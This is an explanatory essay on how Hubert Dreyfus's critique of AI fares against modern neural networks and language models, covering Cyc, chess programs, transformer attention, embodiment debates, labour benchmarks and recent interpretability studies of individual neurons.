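With steady support from 1965, researchers would probably have had a working digit reader by the late 1970s. It could not have become a product until the computing it needed was cheap, probably sometime between the mid-1980s and about 1990. The actual cheque readers of 1996 were therefore perhaps five to ten years late.

The delay to the later breakthrough was probably shorter, between zero and five years. Large companies had enough computing power for something like AlexNet by about 2007, but hardly anyone did before then. Large collections of labelled photographs were also only starting to appear at that time.

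The weakest assumption in both estimates is that networks needed as much computing as they actually used. Researchers with slower machines might have learned to use less. For example, only about 30 of TD-Gammon's 198 inputs are nonzero for any given backgammon position, and a program that skipped the rest would choose moves with about five-sixths less computing. If a larger group of researchers had found ways to train networks with a hundredth of the computing, the breakthrough could have come about eleven years earlier, provided that someone had also collected the data.

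## How well has Dreyfus's critique held up?

Hubert Dreyfus died in 2017, before language models came into wide use, so other people have applied his arguments to them. Schuering and Schmid revisit his work in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, at a time when AI has gone further than even optimists predicted. A neural network that can follow an everyday story supports his case against hand-written rules, but it weakens the doubts he and his brother Stuart later raised about networks.

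### Common sense written by hand

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hubert Dreyfus criticised it in the 1992 edition of his book. Over nearly forty years, Lenat's staff entered millions of facts and rules. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became able to teach itself the rest by reading ordinary text, as Lenat had planned.

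Language models overtook Cyc without any such list. Developers train them mainly to predict the next piece of a text. A current model has no trouble with the story in which Jack will make Janet take a kite back, although nobody gave it a rule about birthday presents.

This strongly supports Dreyfus's claim that people cannot write out their everyday understanding. It does not show that a formal system cannot have such understanding, because a language model is itself a formal system, made up of a very long list of numbers and exact instructions for multiplying and adding them. His claim holds if "rules" means rules about things like kites and birthdays. It is then a claim about one way of programming computers, which is how Dreyfus usually presented it.

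*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the bolder claim that a language model's most valuable abilities cannot be written as rules. It compares them to the skill of Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story who carves an ox by feeling his way between the joints. An engineer who tried to list if-then rules for every wrist angle and knife pressure would never finish. Robotics gives the claim some support, since rule-based programming stalled and robots then gained dexterity through trial and error and by imitating people. But the engineer would not need a rule for every possible angle and pressure. Digital computers store continuous quantities in small steps, including the weights of the networks that now control robots, and small enough steps are adequate.

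Dreyfus also overlooked a way for a machine to use human know-how that nobody has put into rules. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, reconstruct his reasoning about chess. He thought a program had to examine every line of play, find a mathematical shortcut, or use heuristics taken from expert players. Examining every line was impossible in practice, and he believed experts could never state their know-how as heuristics.

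Nim has the kind of shortcut that chess lacks. Two players take turns removing matches from one row at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player who writes the size of each row in binary can win by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. Rows of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and taking two matches from the first row makes it even. Nimrod, a machine built for the 1951 Festival of Britain, played this way without looking ahead.

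IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched ahead and used heuristics, but it also stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had occurred before, the program looked up which moves people had played, how strong those players were and how the games had ended. It gave a bonus to the moves with the best record, and sometimes played one without searching. Martin and Williams call these records a "material sedimentation of human intelligence" and see an affinity between them and language models, which learn from what people have written.

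On television the day after Kasparov's defeat, Dreyfus said he had held from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. His 1965 report implies this, but it also lists chess among "uncomputable games".

In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without records of human games, by playing only against itself, and beat one of the strongest existing programs. Self-play works in chess because the rules determine who has won. Everyday life has no such rules, so machines depend much more on human records to learn common sense.

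### How a transformer finds what is relevant

Transformers avoid Dreyfus's endless series of rules about which facts matter by calculating relevance instead. For each word, or piece of a word, the network computes a list of numbers called a *query*, and for each piece of the text it can look back on, another list called a *key*. Multiplying the query by a key, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score s. The network then turns the scores into shares:

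share of item j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose the word "it" in the kite story scores 3 with Janet's new kite, 1 with Jack's old kite and 0 with the birthday. These scores convert to shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the network mixes in information from the three in those proportions. Real models repeat this many times in every layer. Training sets the weights that produce the queries and keys, so the network does not look up a rule about relevance or a second rule about when to apply the first.

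Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that attention appears to solve the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified. Attention also fits his description of people, who he thought "zero in" on what matters without considering everything else. But it works differently, because a transformer scores every item it processes, however little weight that item receives. Dreyfus was right that more rules about context would not solve the problem, but wrong to think that no kind of calculation could.

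### Networks combined with symbols

Lenat thought the success of language models left a place for his work. He and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that a language model is fluent but unreliable, while Cyc can lay out every step of its reasoning. They thought each could make up for the other's weakness, with Cyc checking the model's output and the model helping to add to Cyc.

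The best results from this kind of combination have come in mathematics. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), by Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a program in which a symbolic engine derives everything it can from the given facts. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model generates an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the engine runs again. The program solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with ten for the best earlier program. The language model provides the kind of suggestion that Newell and Simon had tried to get from heuristics.

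In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers thought it was premature to divide the work between networks and symbols, but by 2024 it no longer was. Still, these successes do not show that common sense can be written down. Points and lines already have exact definitions, so the engine does not need to work out what counts as a line. A symbolic checker for everyday reasoning would need the rules that Cyc's staff spent decades trying to complete.

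### Reasoning and generalisation

In 1965, Hubert predicted that computers would be unable to do most harder mathematics. He was thinking of symbolic programs, and the brothers' later doubts about networks were mainly about generalisation. Minsky and Papert had the strongest doubts that networks could carry out long chains of reasoning.

By late 2026, neural networks were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In October, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions, each involving three of the unknowns. It holds that the time needed to solve such puzzles in the worst case grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than 0.

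In November OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026) and Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) discuss the result. The disproof passed a check by Lean, a symbolic program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean checks finished proofs but does not come up with them, so the network deserves the credit for finding the disproof.

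These results refute the claim that networks cannot reason in steps. Research on how language models reason offers Dreyfus a little more support. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a small set of internal representations that a model can report and use in flexible reasoning. These sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Dreyfus similarly thought that deliberate reasoning rests on skills people exercise without deliberating. The similarity is limited to how the parts work together, and the networks acquired this arrangement without the bodily experience that he thought skills required.

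It is less clear whether networks generalise as people do. The brothers' number puzzle is no longer an obstacle, because a language model asked to continue 1, 2, 4 can answer 7 if the question is about cutting pancakes and 8 if it is about dividing cells. Nobody restricted the model to one kind of rule beforehand, as designers did in the 1980s. But it might reach a sensible answer in a way no person would, and then go wrong where no person would. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not think or reason like humans and how to measure its abilities better. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of AI reasoning far from settled.

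The proofs cannot settle this question, because a proof is valid no matter how the prover found it. In much of everyday life the right answer is whatever people would find reasonable, so a test of the brothers' doubt has to use work that people judge.

### Bodies, needs and culture

The brothers expected that a machine could share people's sense of what matters only if it had human needs, a human-like body and a human upbringing. Several recent writers extend this argument to language models. Shakeri argues that a transformer calculates relevance but does not care about anything in Heidegger's sense, where *care* is roughly the way things matter to someone whose own life is at stake. A model can assign 60% confidence to one interpretation and 40% to another, but in Shakeri's view it cannot recognise that a situation demands commitment instead of a probability.

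A programmer can easily make a system act on the likelier interpretation, so the objection must be that the system has nothing to lose if it is wrong. That may be true, but it is no longer a reason to expect the system to fail. Shakeri concedes that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering, and asks instead what a machine is doing when it performs a task. Unlike Dreyfus's argument, this version could not be refuted by further engineering success.

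*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) connects the argument to something measurable by attributing hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, to the lack of any "existential grounding" behind their words. But language models built in much the same way differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know a fact. Lacking a body cannot explain these differences, because none of the models has one. Training probably matters a good deal.

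Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who has studied communication between people and machines since the 1980s, cites Dreyfus in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (2026) in arguing that the important differences between the two have persisted through every change of technique. People make themselves understood by working out meaning together as a situation unfolds, and Suchman holds that no translation into digital input can capture this ability. Language models can ask what a user meant or correct a misunderstanding, but they usually don't share the user's situation. A colleague in the same room can see the broken printer, while a chatbot depends on what the user thinks to type or photograph.

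The main reply to Dreyfus is that text carries much of a culture's know-how. He thought hardly anyone could say how to sit at a job interview and how to sit in a bar. But no single person has to, because novelists, advice columnists and people complaining online have each described a little of it in passing, and a language model learns from all of them. Madeleine, the blind patient who acquired common sense largely from books read to her, had already made this seem possible. The reply works less well for skills that people seldom describe in useful detail, such as Cook Ding's sense of how hard to press on the knife.

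Some researchers reject the requirement for a body more directly. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) accepts that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body, and that a chatbot's intelligence would differ from ours, but argues that a general concept of intelligence should allow for agents with other bodies or none. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that intelligence requires only *grounding*, the connection between symbols and what they stand for, which it distinguishes from having a body. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats embodiment as a real constraint, well supported by research on cognition and child development, but more contested than the need for grounding. Studies of children are good evidence about how people become intelligent, but much weaker evidence about whether intelligence could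 develop in other ways.

Paid work is a more practical test. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production, and people judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%.

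An agent has to understand a client's brief to do this work, including much that the client leaves unsaid. If such understanding required a human body, the score should have stayed near the bottom. However, the score is still below half, and a person can deliver every project in the index by computer, so the result does not apply to nursing or plumbing.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with the rise on the Remote Labor Index, because the gap can widen while performance on both kinds of task improves.

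The gap seems to support Dreyfus only in part. In 1965 he separated formal activities from the non-formal ones of everyday life, but he expected computers to have trouble with harder mathematics as well, and it is now among their greatest successes. The argument about bodies doesn't explain the gap either, because writing an AI research paper takes no more physical experience than proving a theorem. A likelier explanation is that a computer can mark millions of attempts at a checkable problem during training, while open-ended work needs someone with good judgement to mark it. The brothers had noticed this dependence on human judgement when they said that a network's trainer supplies some of its intelligence.

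### Hidden units with names

In 1988 the brothers thought that most hidden units had no meaning anyone could name, and larger networks seemed to prove them right. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic rated the hidden units, or *neurons*, of a small language model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

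Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected this explanation in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had contained almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements used in later networks, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. One of the best-known puzzles was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that both share.

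The language-model figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two *poles* separately because they can do different jobs. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs. Cammarata calls this spread to related patterns *recursive generalization* and acknowledges that the percentage changes with how one counts such cases and how many of a neuron's weaker responses one includes.

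*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, tests descriptions of neurons instead of counting their jobs. AI agents wrote a short description of what a neuron does. Given only that description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the descriptions also let a model write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in ten billion pieces of ordinary text. Some neurons had several unrelated jobs.

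In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes. A neuron with activation a adds a × w to the model's running calculation, where w is a fixed list of numbers. Shone and Dunlap translated w into words with a tool that identifies what the calculation makes the model more likely to output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

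One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responded to prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron added "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

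The two groups used different methods, and both results count against the brothers' claim that most hidden units have no nameable meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computation can be described using as few neurons as artificial features, which researchers had been extracting to replace neurons. But according to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

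### Do the features add up to a theory?

The Dreyfus brothers' deeper point would stand even if researchers could identify what every hidden unit represents. A theory in their sense needs rules as well as elements with fixed meanings, and a list of features supplies at most the elements.

The new evidence on stable meanings is mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, which is closer to a fixed element than the brothers expected. But "John" contributes to one fact about software and another about the Bible, and its effect on the answer depends on everything else active at the time. The brothers also argued that further training would change what a unit means, as it did for the neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself". However, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that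 when developers train a finished model further, it largely reuses what its neurons already did.

Rules relating the features are still mostly missing, and the number of features makes them hard to find. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that fairly few neurons need explaining. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

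A model can need 286,000 neurons to predict a single piece of text. Someone with a perfect one-line description of each neuron would still need to know how they combine. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Media Monitor*, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Replacing a network with named features and stated rules, and getting nearly the same behaviour, would convincingly answer the Dreyfus brothers. Experiments so far fall well short of that. When Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and substituted values predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable performance, and only for strong activations. Small errors that are harmless in one neuron might still add up to nonsense if hundreds of thousands were replaced.

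Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but it has shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change is not an admission that full decomposition is impossible. But one of the groups best equipped to answer the Dreyfus brothers' question about whether a network's features form a theory now gives it less priority.
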